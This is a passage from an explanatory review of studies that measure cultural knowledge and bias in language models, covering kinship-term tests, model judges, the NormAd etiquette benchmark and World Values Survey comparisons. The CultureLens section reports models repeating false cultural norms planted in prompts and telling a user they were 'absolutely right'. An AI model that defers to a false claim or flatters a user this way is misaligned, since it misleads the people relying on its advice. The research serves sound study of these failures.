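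The study also tested what the models represent internally. The researchers gave each model a sentence containing a name and its role, and trained a simple classifier to identify the culture from the model's internal activity. The classifier was right 79% of the time, compared with 60% for a classifier that used only the spelling of the names. Because the sentence included the name, the result shows that a model can often tell which culture a name belongs to, but not that it could have recalled the name.

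The paper concludes that models have the right knowledge but fail to use it when they write an answer. The selection task doesn't establish this, because models can solve it with less knowledge. If the question is about the Finnish sky god, only one of the ten names is Finnish, so a model that recognises a Finnish name can choose correctly without knowing which Finnish god ruled the sky. To write the name without options, it needs to know that too. Many of the wrong written answers named another figure from the right mythology, which fits this explanation.

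The answer key widens the gap further because it gives Thor as the Norse sky god, although the paper notes that the chief sky god was Odin. A model that writes "Odin" gets no credit, but a model given the options can pick Thor because it is the only Norse name listed. The researchers also turned off written reasoning for the two Qwen 3.6 models, which might have recalled more names with it on.

#### Using a word in a message

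Hindi has several words for what English calls an "uncle", including *chacha* for a father's younger brother and *tau* for a father's elder brother. Pardasani and Singh tested 25 such relationships in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. In one task, the model chose the right term from four options. In the other, it wrote a birthday greeting or a wedding invitation to, for example, "my father's younger brother". A program then checked whether the message contained an accepted term in the right script.

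Many failures were cultural errors. When the prompt named the exact relationship, 52% of the failed messages contained another family term from the researchers' lists. In Hindi, GPT-OSS 120B addressed a maternal grandmother with the word for a paternal one. On matched pairs of Hindi terms, it was 90 points more accurate for the father's side of the family than for the mother's.

Other failures had little to do with culture. Llama 3.3 70B chose the right Korean term every time but wrote all 162 of its Korean messages in Latin letters, so it scored zero on them. A good birthday greeting also counts as wrong if it leaves out the family term. In the multiple-choice questions, most of the wrong options were easy to rule out. For the father's younger brother in Hindi, they included the words for a nephew and for a mother's sister. Pardasani and Singh therefore describe the result as a gap between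 formats, not as proof that the models knew the terms. They suggest a test in which the model receives the correct term and only has to use it, which would show how many failures come from writing the message.

Low scores on such a task are avoidable. GLM-5.1, a newer open model, used an accepted term in 72% of its messages, twice the rate of GPT-OSS 120B.

### Pattern matching or partial knowledge

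A model that picks the right option but cannot write the answer may have guessed from surface clues, or it may know the fact weakly. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, followed open models through training and found that they learned to recognise a fact as true before they could produce it, much as people can recognise a name they can't recall. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, found that training models only on multiple-choice questions also made their open answers more consistent across languages, so the two formats must draw on some of the same abilities.

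For CAB-Igbo in English, surface clues remain the better explanation, because even very small models got nearly everything right. In the mythology study, every option plays the same role in its own tradition, so partial knowledge is the more likely explanation. Either way, a high multiple-choice score is weak evidence that a model can explain a custom when asked without answer options.

### Model judges and cultural accuracy

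Uzor and colleagues compared Gemini 2.0 Flash's grades with their linguist's on 1,238 answers by the other seven models. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.833 for language quality but only 0.112 for accuracy. Gemini's average accuracy grade was 0.574 out of 2, and the linguist's was 0.054.

Gemini was poorly suited to judging the answers. The linguist rated only 26% of Gemini's own free answers fully accurate, so it probably could not recognise many of the other models' mistakes. A correct answer to compare against would have made the task easier, but the paper doesn't print the judge's prompt, so readers can't tell whether Gemini had one. Some of the disagreement may also come from the linguist's strictness, since only one person graded the answers.

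*JuICE* (2026) provides better evidence because it used 44 native speakers and newer model judges. The speakers marked cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 long answers about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. An error counted only if the speakers who checked it agreed. The researchers then measured how well the model judges found the same errors, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a judge misses errors or flags things that are not errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.51, GPT-5.5 0.50 and Claude Opus 4.7 0.44. No judge found more than 48% of the errors the speakers had found.

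These scores may overstate how well Gemini and GPT did, because earlier models from the same two families had proposed some of the errors in the dataset. The judges tended to miss errors that were not plain factual mistakes. In one story set in Bangladesh, a character goes to a coffee shop, but local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Another story presents jasmine as a pleasant smell in an Indonesian city, although people there associate it with funerals. Judges found more errors of this kind when the researchers gave them a list of error types with examples.

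Model judges can also be harsher than human raters. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), GPT-5.2 mostly marked teaching material in ten African languages lower than native speakers did. Because the bias can go in either direction, a researcher can't correct for it by taking a fixed amount off every score.

A model's reliability as a judge also varies between communities. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), people from five African communities rated AI-generated stories. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.88 with those of the Luo raters but only 0.28 with those of the AmaXhosa raters. This gap isn't due to disagreement within the groups, which were about equally consistent. A model checked against one community may therefore be of little use as a judge for another.

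### Judges that ignore the user's culture

In CAB-Igbo, the judge had to know facts. A judge may also have to decide whether a reply is acceptable, and people in different countries may disagree about that. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) studies such judgements for six kinds of behaviour, including political bias, stereotyping and encouraging a user's delusions. In one case from the Philippines, an AI system rejects *usog*, a folk explanation of illness, but agrees to record it beside the patient's symptoms for a doctor. The annotators had to decide whether this validates the belief.

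The researchers recruited five people in each of 12 countries, and each person labelled 31 cases "yes", "partially" or "no". The majority verdict was the same in all 12 countries on only one of the 11 underlying questions. Annotators in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter than the others about stereotypes. Some of this variation may come from the cases, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a different set for each country.

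Claude Opus 4.5 agreed best with the majority in each country, with a weighted kappa of 0.633. Pairs of annotators from the same country agreed much less, at 0.280 overall, ranging from 0.543 in Nigeria to 0.103 in France. A majority verdict is steadier than any one person's opinion and therefore easier to match, so the model's higher score does not make it a better judge than a local person.

Ayad and colleagues say, without giving figures, that the judges leaned towards a single typical viewpoint and adjusted their verdicts to the country less than local people did. This matters because such a judge could agree well with people on average and still be wrong wherever a country's view is unusual. Their study concerns opinions about behaviour, so it cannot confirm or refute what Uzor and colleagues found about facts.

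### What human grading costs

Ayad and colleagues paid $3,022.50 for their 1,860 human labels, or about $1.63 each, after two pilot rounds that cost another $2,362.50. Pay ranged from $5 an hour in India to $15 in Germany and Canada. They spent $1,300 on using AI models over the whole project.

At $1.63 an answer, paying one person to grade every free answer in CAB-Igbo (296 questions, three language settings and eight models) would cost about $11,500. It would probably cost more, since checking an explanation in Igbo takes longer than choosing between three labels. Having a second person grade every answer too would double the cost. Uzor and colleagues say they had one linguist grade a fifth of the questions because they were short of resources.

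Having a model grade the language and a person grade the accuracy, as their results might suggest, would save little work because the person would still have to read every answer. Short-answer questions, like those in the mythology study, are easier to grade because a program can check the answers against a key, but they can't show whether a model understands why people follow a custom.

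## Judging everyday conduct: NormAd

A norm judgement is much easier to mark than a written explanation, because the model only has to say whether someone behaved acceptably. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) collected such judgements in *NormAd*, using short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, to test whether models can apply a custom to a particular situation and not only recite it. The corrected release of the benchmark has 2,615 stories. Bias here means an accuracy gap between countries.

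### One dinner, three kinds of context

In one story, Sarah goes to a friend's home for dinner and starts eating with her left hand when the food arrives. The model has to say whether this was socially acceptable, and it can answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither". The story doesn't say where the friend lives. A separate line of context comes in three versions:

- **A rule:** the model reads that people should avoid eating with the left hand. No country appears, and the model only has to compare Sarah's action with the rule.
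- **A country and a value:** the model reads "India" and a phrase about respect for traditional cleanliness and hygiene. It has to work out what cleanliness has to do with the choice of hand.
- **A country alone:** the model reads "India" and has to know the custom already.

The correct answer is "No" in all three cases. If a model answers correctly when given the rule but wrongly when given the country, it can probably apply the custom but hasn't learned that India has it. This inference is reasonable for Sarah's story but fails for almost a third of the benchmark.

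### Where the stories came from

The customs come from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website that draws on interviews with people from each community. GPT-4 Turbo turned the site's etiquette entries into stories and wrote a rule and a value for each story. The character follows a local custom in a "Yes" story and breaks one in a "No" story.

For the third kind, Rao and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a custom from another part of the world and told it to write a story in which someone disregards a completely different rule. Those instructions gave the correct answer as "Irrelevant", but the test given to the models used the word "Neither" instead, with no explanation of what it meant.

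GPT-4 then checked the stories, and crowd workers in the United States, Mexico and India reviewed a sample of 300. When they saw the rule, they agreed with the benchmark's label 87% of the time. They compared the rules with the text of the Cultural Atlas, not with life in the country, so the accuracy of the answer key depends on that website's accuracy. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Atlas gives the dominant account of each country and leaves out regional and class differences.

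### The findings of 2024

When given the rule, GPT-4 judged 87.6% of the stories correctly and Mistral 7B judged 81.8%. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it helped write the stories. The best models' accuracy fell to between 59% and 63% when they were given a country and a value instead, and to between 51% and 56% when they were given only a country.

People did much better. Two graduate students scored 95.6% on 480 stories when given the rule. Students from China, India and South Korea scored 91.6% when given a country and a value, but they judged only 12 stories about each country. Nobody measured how well people do when given only the country.

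Rao and colleagues concluded that models adapt poorly to other cultures, and that the better models did best on English-speaking countries and worse on African and Islamic ones. Gift-giving was the hardest topic. In one story, a guest brings 11 roses. The rule allows any odd number except 13, but GPT-3.5 Turbo called the gift unacceptable.

NormAd also suggests that the models may be too agreeable. The five best models did well on "Yes" stories and worse on "No" stories. Even when given the rule, they recognised only 42% of the "Neither" stories, compared with 98% for the students.

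### Two decisions in one answer

Singh and colleagues audit the "Neither" stories. Each answer combines two decisions, which they call applicability (whether the rule bears on what the character did) and conformity (whether the character followed the rule). Conformity matters only if the rule applies.

In one story, Maria arrives early at a gathering, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The rule attached to the story is about dressing neatly and not wearing old or dirty clothes. Because the rule doesn't cover greetings or thanks, the correct label is "Neither". A careful reader who sees the rule can work this out, as GPT-5.6 Luna did.

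In the country version, the model is given only the story and the word "Peru", without the rule. The story was originally for Austria, so even the country is incidental. GPT-5.6 Luna now answered "No" and Mistral 7B answered "Yes". "Yes" seems the sensible answer, since Peruvians would probably not object to a guest who says thank you. But the answer key is still "Neither", because of a rule about clothes that the model was not shown, so even a Peruvian etiquette expert would probably be marked wrong.

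A model that never answers "Neither" can score at most 69.5% at the country level, because only 1,818 of the 2,615 stories are labelled "Yes" (943) or "No" (875). Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65.3% at this level without identifying a single "Neither" story, so it judged about 94% of the "Yes" and "No" stories correctly (65.3 ÷ 69.5).

Given only the country, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 55.9%, which looks no better than the best models of 2024, but it got about 80% of the "Yes" and "No" stories right. It trails Gemini 3.8 Flash by 9 points on the published score and by 14 points on the stories that have a discoverable answer.

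*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) took NormAd scores at face value, as a measure of whether a model can apply cultural knowledge in context. The paper used the benchmark as one of four tests of whether language models built for India fit Indian culture better than global ones do. Its Indian set had 29 stories, so a single story moves a model's score by more than three points, and any "Neither" stories in the set would lower every model's country-level score regardless of its knowledge of India. The paper's overall conclusion, that the Indian models fit no better, also rests on two large opinion surveys and a study of 115 Indian writers.

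### Scoring each decision separately

Singh and colleagues wrote separate questions for applicability and conformity and gave both to seven models. Five were small open models: Mistral 7B, Ministral 3 3B, two sizes of Qwen3.5 and a small Gemma 4. The other two were GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which they class as frontier models. The applicability question asks only whether the rule, or the country's norms, apply to the action. For the conformity question, they left out the "Neither" stories and asked only whether the action is acceptable, allowing just "Yes" or "No" as an answer.

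Plain accuracy would be misleading for the first question. A model that called every rule relevant would be right 69.5% of the time without reading anything. The audit therefore uses Youden's J, a measure from medical testing:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

For applicability, sensitivity is the share of irrelevant rules that the model labels irrelevant, and specificity is the share of relevant rules that it labels relevant. The model that labels everything relevant has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its J is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. A perfect model has a J of 1, and a model with a negative J does worse than guessing.

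For conformity, the two shares are the proportion of acceptable actions that the model accepts and the proportion of unacceptable actions that it rejects. When given only the country, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 97.0% of the acceptable actions and rejected 59.8% of the unacceptable ones, so its J was 0.970 + 0.598 − 1 = 0.568. Ministral 3 3B rejected almost everything, including about 90% of the acceptable actions. Its J was only 0.098, although its accuracy was just over 50%.

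These are the averages for the seven models:

| Decision | J with the rule | J with country and value | J with country alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | 0.629 | 0.237 | 0.045 |
| Conformity | 0.876 | 0.679 | 0.534 |

When the prompt gives only the country instead of the rule, applicability falls 93%, from 0.629 to 0.045, and conformity falls 39%, from 0.876 to 0.534.

The applicability score collapses mostly because the test is flawed. Given only the country, the model has to decide whether Peru's norms apply to how Maria greets her host. They surely do, but the answer key marks them as not applicable. A well-informed person would probably also get a J close to zero, though there is no human score for this version to confirm it. Singh and colleagues say the country-level result partly reflects a less answerable question.

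The fall in conformity is more informative about cultural knowledge. Every "Yes" or "No" story is based on a local custom, so a model that knows the custom can answer without seeing the rule. Gemini 3.8 Flash's J fell only slightly, from 0.965 with the rule to 0.878 with only the country. GPT-5.6 Luna's J fell from 0.964 to 0.568, mostly because it accepted actions that break local customs. For example, it accepted 19 of the 22 violations of gift customs in stories set in Latin America, while Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted one. With only the country, the larger Qwen3.5 model (9 billion parameters) also had a higher J than GPT-5.6 Luna.

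Some of these mistakes may be errors in the answer key. In one story, Alice confirms a time and then arrives ten minutes late, and the label for Britain is "No", meaning her behaviour is not acceptable. Mistral 7B agreed when it was given the rule about punctuality, but accepted her lateness when it was given only the country. Whether that second answer is wrong depends on whether British hosts would mind a ten-minute delay, and the people who checked the benchmark were not in Britain.

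The audit provides only weak evidence of an accuracy gap between cultures. When given only the country, the seven models averaged 55% on English-speaking countries, 50% on African and Islamic ones, 58% on Confucian ones and 49% on Latin American ones. Most of these differences are within the margin of error. The averages weight the three labels equally, so "Neither" stories, which the models got wrong almost everywhere, count for a third of each average. The gap on the other stories is therefore probably larger.

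### Why small models had more trouble

A good applicability question should get the same answer whether or not the character behaved well. A rule about punctuality is as relevant to a guest who arrives late as to one who arrives on time. Singh and colleagues checked this by comparing how often each model said "does not apply" for "No" stories and for "Yes" stories. The rule always applies in both groups, so the rates should be equal.

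When the rule was visible, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash called it irrelevant about equally often whether the character had followed or broken it, with differences of less than one percentage point. The five small models called it irrelevant 37.8 points more often, on average, when the character had broken it, with differences ranging from 6 points for Qwen3.5 9B to 60 for Ministral 3 3B. These models seem to call a rule irrelevant as another way of disapproving of the action.

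Small models, then, don't fully separate the two decisions even when the questions are asked separately. Asking Gemma 4 to write a short rationale before its answer cut the difference from 56 points to 15, although the researchers also changed the software that ran the model. GPT-5.6 Luna kept the decisions apart without reasoning, so reasoning isn't essential. The audit suggests that small models can't represent the distinction well. That is plausible, but it remains a guess because the audit included only two larger models, which also differ from the small ones in training.

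### Rewording the question

One remedy is to tell the model what "Neither" means. Singh and colleagues tried three explanations and one new set of answer options. The table shows the average share of stories the seven models got right.

| Version of the question | "Neither" stories, with rule | "Yes" and "No" stories, with rule | "Neither" stories, country alone | "Yes" and "No" stories, country alone |
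|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 92% | 5% | 76% |
| Defines "Neither" | 80% | 79% | 17% | 70% |
| Defines all three answers | 73% | 93% | 8% | 75% |
| Permits "Neither" without defining it | 66% | 89% | 19% | 68% |
| Four options that state relevance | 94% | 55% | 69% | 36% |

When models are shown the rule, the wording of the prompt makes a large difference. Defining all three answers raised the share of "Neither" stories that models recognised from 47% to 73%, without reducing accuracy on the other stories. When only "Neither" was defined, the two larger models reached about 87%. Part of what Rao and colleagues interpreted as agreeableness in 2024 may therefore have been uncertainty about an undefined answer, although they tested different models. Their students coped with the same three labels, which suggests that the wording was unclear but usable.

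Some of the improvement had little to do with understanding. The fourth version in the table only instructs models to choose "Neither" when a situation is not clearly "Yes" or "No", without defining any of the answers. It still produced more than half the gain that came from defining "Neither", apparently because models had tended to avoid that answer.

When the prompt gave only the country, no version of the question worked. With the four-option question, models put 69% of the "Neither" stories in the irrelevant category, but they also put 59% of the "Yes" and "No" stories there, so the J for this answer was only 0.69 − 0.59 = 0.10. Overall accuracy fell to about 46%, below the original 55%. A definition couldn't help the models decide whether a rule applied, because the prompt didn't contain the rule.

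Singh and colleagues recommend separate scores for applicability and conformity. A simpler fix for anyone using the existing data is to report country-level results only for the "Yes" and "No" stories.

A middle answer can also fail because people disagree about when it applies. For *Can I introduce my boyfriend to my grandmother?* (Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024), three Iranians labelled 1,699 kinds of conduct as "Expected", "Normal" or "Taboo" in Iran. "Normal" meant tolerated but not necessarily common. Models were again worst on the middle label. When GPT-4o answered in English about Iran, its F1 was 0.81 for "Taboo" and 0.79 for "Expected" but only 0.19 for "Normal". The annotators also agreed less on "Normal" than on "Taboo", scoring 0.38 and 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Unlike NormAd's prompt, which leaves out the precise meaning of its middle label, the prompt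 here defines "Normal", but people still disagree about which conduct fits the definition.

The Iranian labels can also depend on who is acting. Singing loudly and dancing in a bazaar is labelled normal for a man but taboo for a woman. A story that gives only a country and a first name leaves much of this context unspecified.

### What a country's name adds

A model that judges 94% of the answerable stories correctly has not necessarily learned the etiquette of 75 countries, because many customs in the benchmark are good manners in most places. In one story for Egypt, where the correct answer is "Yes", Sarah greets everyone present before she sits down. A model could answer correctly without any information about Egypt.

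Rao and colleagues also ran their stories with no context, which gives a rough idea of how much naming the country helps. Averaged over the three labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 44% with no context to 49% with the country, and Mistral 7B's rose from 48% to 54%. Most of the country-level score in 2024 therefore came from the story itself. Singh and colleagues don't report this comparison for the newer models, so it is unclear how much of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 94% depends on the name of the country.

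A better way to test for knowledge of differences is to ask about the same behaviour everywhere. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses survey ratings from 25,422 people in 90 societies. People rated, on a six-point scale, how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as talking, kissing and reading a newspaper, were in each of 10 situations. Unlike surveys of broad values, the ratings concern particular acts. They also record degrees of approval, which NormAd's key does not. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society.

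All four models underestimated the differences between societies, with estimates that varied only 43% to 49% as much as the real ratings. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For the average scenario, the correlation between estimated and real ratings across societies was 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and between 0.23 and 0.27 for the others. They did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary acts such as talking, perhaps because people write more about customs that can cause scandal.

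Prompts in the local language helped a little. However, none of the four models reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, in either English or Arabic.

The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of the respondents in each society were students. But students' ratings were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about university students barely improved its estimates.

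These results are compatible with a high score on NormAd. To answer "Yes" or "No" correctly, a model only has to judge whether an action is acceptable, not know how much two countries differ. NormAd's customs were also notable enough to be listed on a reference website, which models may well have read in training, whereas hardly anyone writes down how Algerians and Saudis differ over reading a newspaper in company.

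### Knowing a norm and following one

When NormAd's prompt includes the rule, a model that has never heard of the custom about left hands can still judge that Sarah acted wrongly. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that this version mostly involves comparing two pieces of text. It usefully tests whether a model can follow a norm it is given, but a model could do equally well with an invented norm.

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by giving models false norms. Its benchmark, CultureLens, has 9,261 situations from 75 countries, also drawn from the Cultural Atlas and generated with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each situation has a true norm and a false one that contradicts it. In Indonesia, for example, people generally don't open a present in front of the giver, and the false norm is that they open it at once. The model chooses between two actions, one for each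 norm, so random guessing is right half the time.

| What the model sees | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 69.9% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| Country | 75.6% | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| Country and true norm | 93.4% | 98.1% | 98.3% |
| Country and false norm | 36.0% | 29.1% | 44.0% |

A model that always followed the supplied norm would score 100% with the true norm and 0% with the false one, while a model that relied only on its own knowledge would score the same with both. Gemma 3 scored 98.1% with the true norm and 29.1% with the false one, so it was much closer to following the supplied norm. Comparing the first two rows also confirms that naming the country adds only 6 to 11 points to what models score from the situation alone.

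The effect was stronger when models wrote advice in their own words. When the prompt included a false norm, only 17.6% of Llama's answers, 16.2% of Gemma's and 42.9% of Qwen's matched the real custom. Given only the country, Llama wrote that in Sweden it is polite to decline a second helping. When the prompt included the claim that declining is impolite, Llama repeated it as a fact about Sweden.

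Lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of these failures. In situations where a model had given the right advice from the country alone, Llama and Gemma repeated it only about a quarter of the time after the false norm was added, and Qwen about half the time. Arif and colleagues then kept the false norm in Llama's and Gemma's prompts but blocked its words from influencing the answer. In the situations each model had originally got right, the share of correct advice rose from 25.5% to 88.9% for Llama and from 17.6% to 85.7% for Gemma. Blocking the words everywhere is close to deleting the sentence, so that recovery is expected. But blocking them in only a few middle layers of the network had most of the same effect, and the models took in true norms at the same point as false ones. Nothing at that stage seems to check the norm against the model's knowledge of the country.

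How the prompt presented the false norm made a large difference to the models' accuracy. When the prompt attributed the norm to a guide to local customs, each model gave the correct advice in 5% to 8% of cases. When the user expressed doubt about the norm, the figures rose to 43% for Llama, 60% for Gemma and 91% for Qwen. This matters for systems that look up documents before they answer, since they would present a mistaken travel guide to the model along with its source.

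Naming the country also made models more likely to accept a norm, whether or not it was true. Without a country, Qwen called a real Saudi gesture for "come here" incorrect and possibly rude. When the prompt added "Saudi Arabia", it said the user was absolutely right.

Following a false norm is not always a mistake. NormAd's prompt tells the model to judge by the given rule alone, so a model that applied a false rule there would be following instructions. In CultureLens, Qwen often treated the false norm as a condition of the scenario, and sometimes added that the usual custom was different. A user may also be describing a family or village whose habits differ from the national norm. The three models are fairly small, and larger ones may reject false claims more often.

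A high score when the prompt states a true norm is poor evidence of cultural knowledge, because the same deference to the prompt produces a low score when the norm is false. When Arif and colleagues trained the models on correct advice for each country, the models gave better advice from the country alone but became even more likely to accept a false norm. Llama's rate of correct advice when given a false norm fell from 17.3% to 5.7%. Adding training examples that corrected false norms raised that rate to 85.4%, and the models resisted false norms just as well for countries not in the training data. But they also followed true norms 5 to 7 points less often than before training, and became less likely to go along with a genuine request from a person in the scenario.

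## Value surveys given to models: the cultural map

People in every country disagree about divorce and abortion, so a test of opinions on them can't use an answer key with one correct verdict per country, as tests built on etiquette stories do. Researchers instead borrow questions from surveys and compare a model's answers with national averages. Many use the World Values Survey, an academic project that has questioned people around the world since the early 1980s. One question is "How justifiable do you think homosexuality is?", answered on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

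These studies use "bias" to mean a lean towards some cultures' values when the prompt names no country, and a gap in accuracy between countries when it names one.

### Two axes from ten questions

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the survey to draw a map on which each country is a point. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, authority and family, up to secular-rational values. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance, gender equality and political participation.

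According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), countries have kept very stable positions relative to one another, while populations move towards the upper right as they become richer and better educated. The survey's organisers describe this movement as moral progress, but a researcher can measure distances on the map without accepting that view.

Ten survey questions determine a country's position on the cultural map. They cover happiness, trust, authority, petitions, God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, the country's goals and the qualities children should learn. A program puts the answers on a common scale, then applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of answers that capture the most variation between people. The first two sums are the map's coordinates. In one version of the map, they captured 39% of the variation in individual answers,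 so a model and a country can share a position and still disagree on several questions.

### Where the GPT models landed

That version comes from *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023). The final paper, published in 2024, covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The researchers told each model that it was "an average human being" answering a survey and asked the ten questions in English. They converted the answers to coordinates in the same way as people's answers, then measured the straight-line distance from the resulting point to each of 107 countries and territories. For every model except GPT-3, they averaged the results over ten similar descriptions, such as "a typical person".

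All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was 0.24 from Sweden and 5.14 from Jordan. Every model leaned towards self-expression. The models differed more on the traditional–secular axis, with no trend from older to newer models.

The results are harder to interpret because the prompt describes the model as "an average human being". Taken literally, the prompt has a correct answer near the middle of the map, where the average respondent scores about 0.4 for self-expression. Nguyen and Ahmad, who later repeated the test, report that the original study placed GPT at 3.35. The models may have predicted the average human badly, or ignored the description and given their usual answers. Tao and colleagues assume the models gave their usual answers, but their test can't show which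 explanation is right.

A model also gives a single answer to each question, whereas a country's score is an average of many people's answers. In the repeat by Nguyen and Ahmad, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini rated homosexuality 10, the top of the scale, under every wording. A country could average 10 only if every respondent chose 10. A few extreme answers can therefore push a model past the countries it most resembles. GPT-4o-mini scored 6.05 on the self-expression axis.

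### What naming a country changed

Tao and colleagues then told the models that they were born and living in a particular country. On average, this brought GPT-4o about a third closer to the real national positions. It helped for 71% of countries and territories, and either didn't help or made the match worse for the rest.

| Country or territory | GPT-4o's distance, no country named | Distance with the country named |
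|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Average of all 107 | 2.42 | 1.57 |

The Finnish result shows that a model's default position reveals little about its knowledge of a culture. GPT-4o's default answers happened to resemble Finnish ones, but when asked to answer as a Finn, it moved more than two units away. If it had reproduced Finnish values accurately, it would have stayed where it was.

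Prompting a model in a country's language can't reliably replace naming the country. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared models with survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Google's Gemma models matched local opinion better where they were better at the language, but OpenAI's models and the open OLMo models showed no consistent pattern.

### Predicting what other people think

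Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, asked whether a model can predict the moral views of people in other countries. They used average ratings from 55 countries of how justifiable people find 19 kinds of conduct, including divorce, suicide and political violence.

The researchers tested GPT-2 and GPT-3, older models that only continue a text, by comparing the probabilities of opposite endings to a sentence. Suppose a model is given "In Jordan getting a divorce is" and assigns "right" a probability of 2% and "wrong" 4%. Its score is the logarithm of the ratio, ln(0.02 ÷ 0.04) = −0.69, and a negative score counts as disapproval. They averaged the scores from five pairs of endings.

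GPT-3's scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the real ratings, compared with 0.21 for the largest GPT-2 model tested. When the sentences named no country, GPT-3's scores correlated at 0.85 with moral ratings from English speakers, but that was an easier test, with acts such as killing, on which most people agree. The models predicted views in rich Western countries better than views elsewhere. GPT-3's scores also overstated how acceptable respondents outside the rich West found wife-beating and political violence.

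Even the correlation of 0.41 probably overstates how well GPT-3 captured differences between countries. It covers all topics and countries together, so a model can raise its score by rating violence as worse than divorce, as people do nearly everywhere. Ramezani and Xu also tested whether models could identify the topics that divide countries most. GPT-3 showed no significant sign that it could, and rated stealing as more controversial than abortion.

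Training GPT-2 on most countries' survey answers raised its correlation for the countries left out from 0.23 to 0.76. Some of that gain may again come from learning how the topics rank, because the training data included all of them. When the researchers left out topics instead of countries, the correlation rose only from 0.29 to 0.51. Training on the survey also lowered the model's agreement with the English speakers' ratings, from 0.80 to about 0.7.

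### Endorsing a view and predicting one

A model could rate homosexuality 10 when asked for its own view and still predict correctly that people in a religious country would rate it near 1. Survey questions can therefore measure either the values a model endorses or its knowledge of other people's values. Having the model play a person from the country, as GPT-4o did for Finland, measures something between the two.

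In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether these requests produce the same answers. They gave four models 101 questions from the survey, covering 13 countries. One prompt contained only the question. For Jordan, the others added "I am from Jordan", told the model to answer as if it were from there, or asked how someone from there would answer.

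When the prompt named no country, GPT-5.4's answers were about 0.34 away from the national answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mentioning the user's country reduced this distance by 0.007, asking the model to role-play reduced it by 0.031, and asking it to predict the answers reduced it by 0.073. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B also did best when asked to predict, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by nearly the same small amount with all three prompts. Even a perfect predictor would remain some distance away, because one answer cannot match a population whose members disagree.

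The improvements were largest on religion and small or absent on trust in institutions. For GPT-5.4, prediction reduced the distance by 0.11 on average for three Arabic-speaking countries but by only 0.01 for Britain. The models seem to reproduce large, well-known differences between countries but to make small corrections poorly, which fits GPT-4o's trouble with Finland.

Asking a model for a spread of answers avoids comparing its single answer with the answers of many people. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash give a probability for each possible answer, and placed the results for 40 countries on their own version of the map. On this map the average country is 0.40 units from the centre. The models' average error was 0.49 to 0.62 units when the country wasn't named and 0.15 to 0.24 units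 when it was. Naming the country removed 61% to 71% of the distance, compared with 35% for GPT-4o in the earlier study. The newer models, the change of method and memory of the survey's public results could each have contributed to the difference.

These models were worse at tracking change. On average, their picture of a country best matched a survey taken 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one. Ten countries had clearly moved in one direction, and when the prompt gave the year of each survey, the models typically reproduced only 45% to 68% of that movement. Six other countries had reversed course, and the four models reproduced the reversal in four of the 24 tests.

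### Answers that depend on the format

All these comparisons assume that a model's answer stays much the same if a researcher asks slightly differently. Khan and colleagues tested this in 2025 on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They used 180 opinion questions with four answer options each, along with answers from people in 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options and also had models reply with either a number or the full text of an option.

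With answers scaled from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. That is about a third of the gap between adjacent answer options, so a test must give very consistent results to detect national differences. The changes in format often moved a model's average by more than 0.114.

In a less direct experiment, GPT-4o rewrote cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the five models rated the results. Their preferences changed when they had to give a reason first, especially between letters stressing long-term and short-term goals. They also changed when the prompt made the model a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Khan and colleagues treat those roles as interchangeable, but an employer and an applicant might reasonably prefer different letters, so some of this variation may not be noise.

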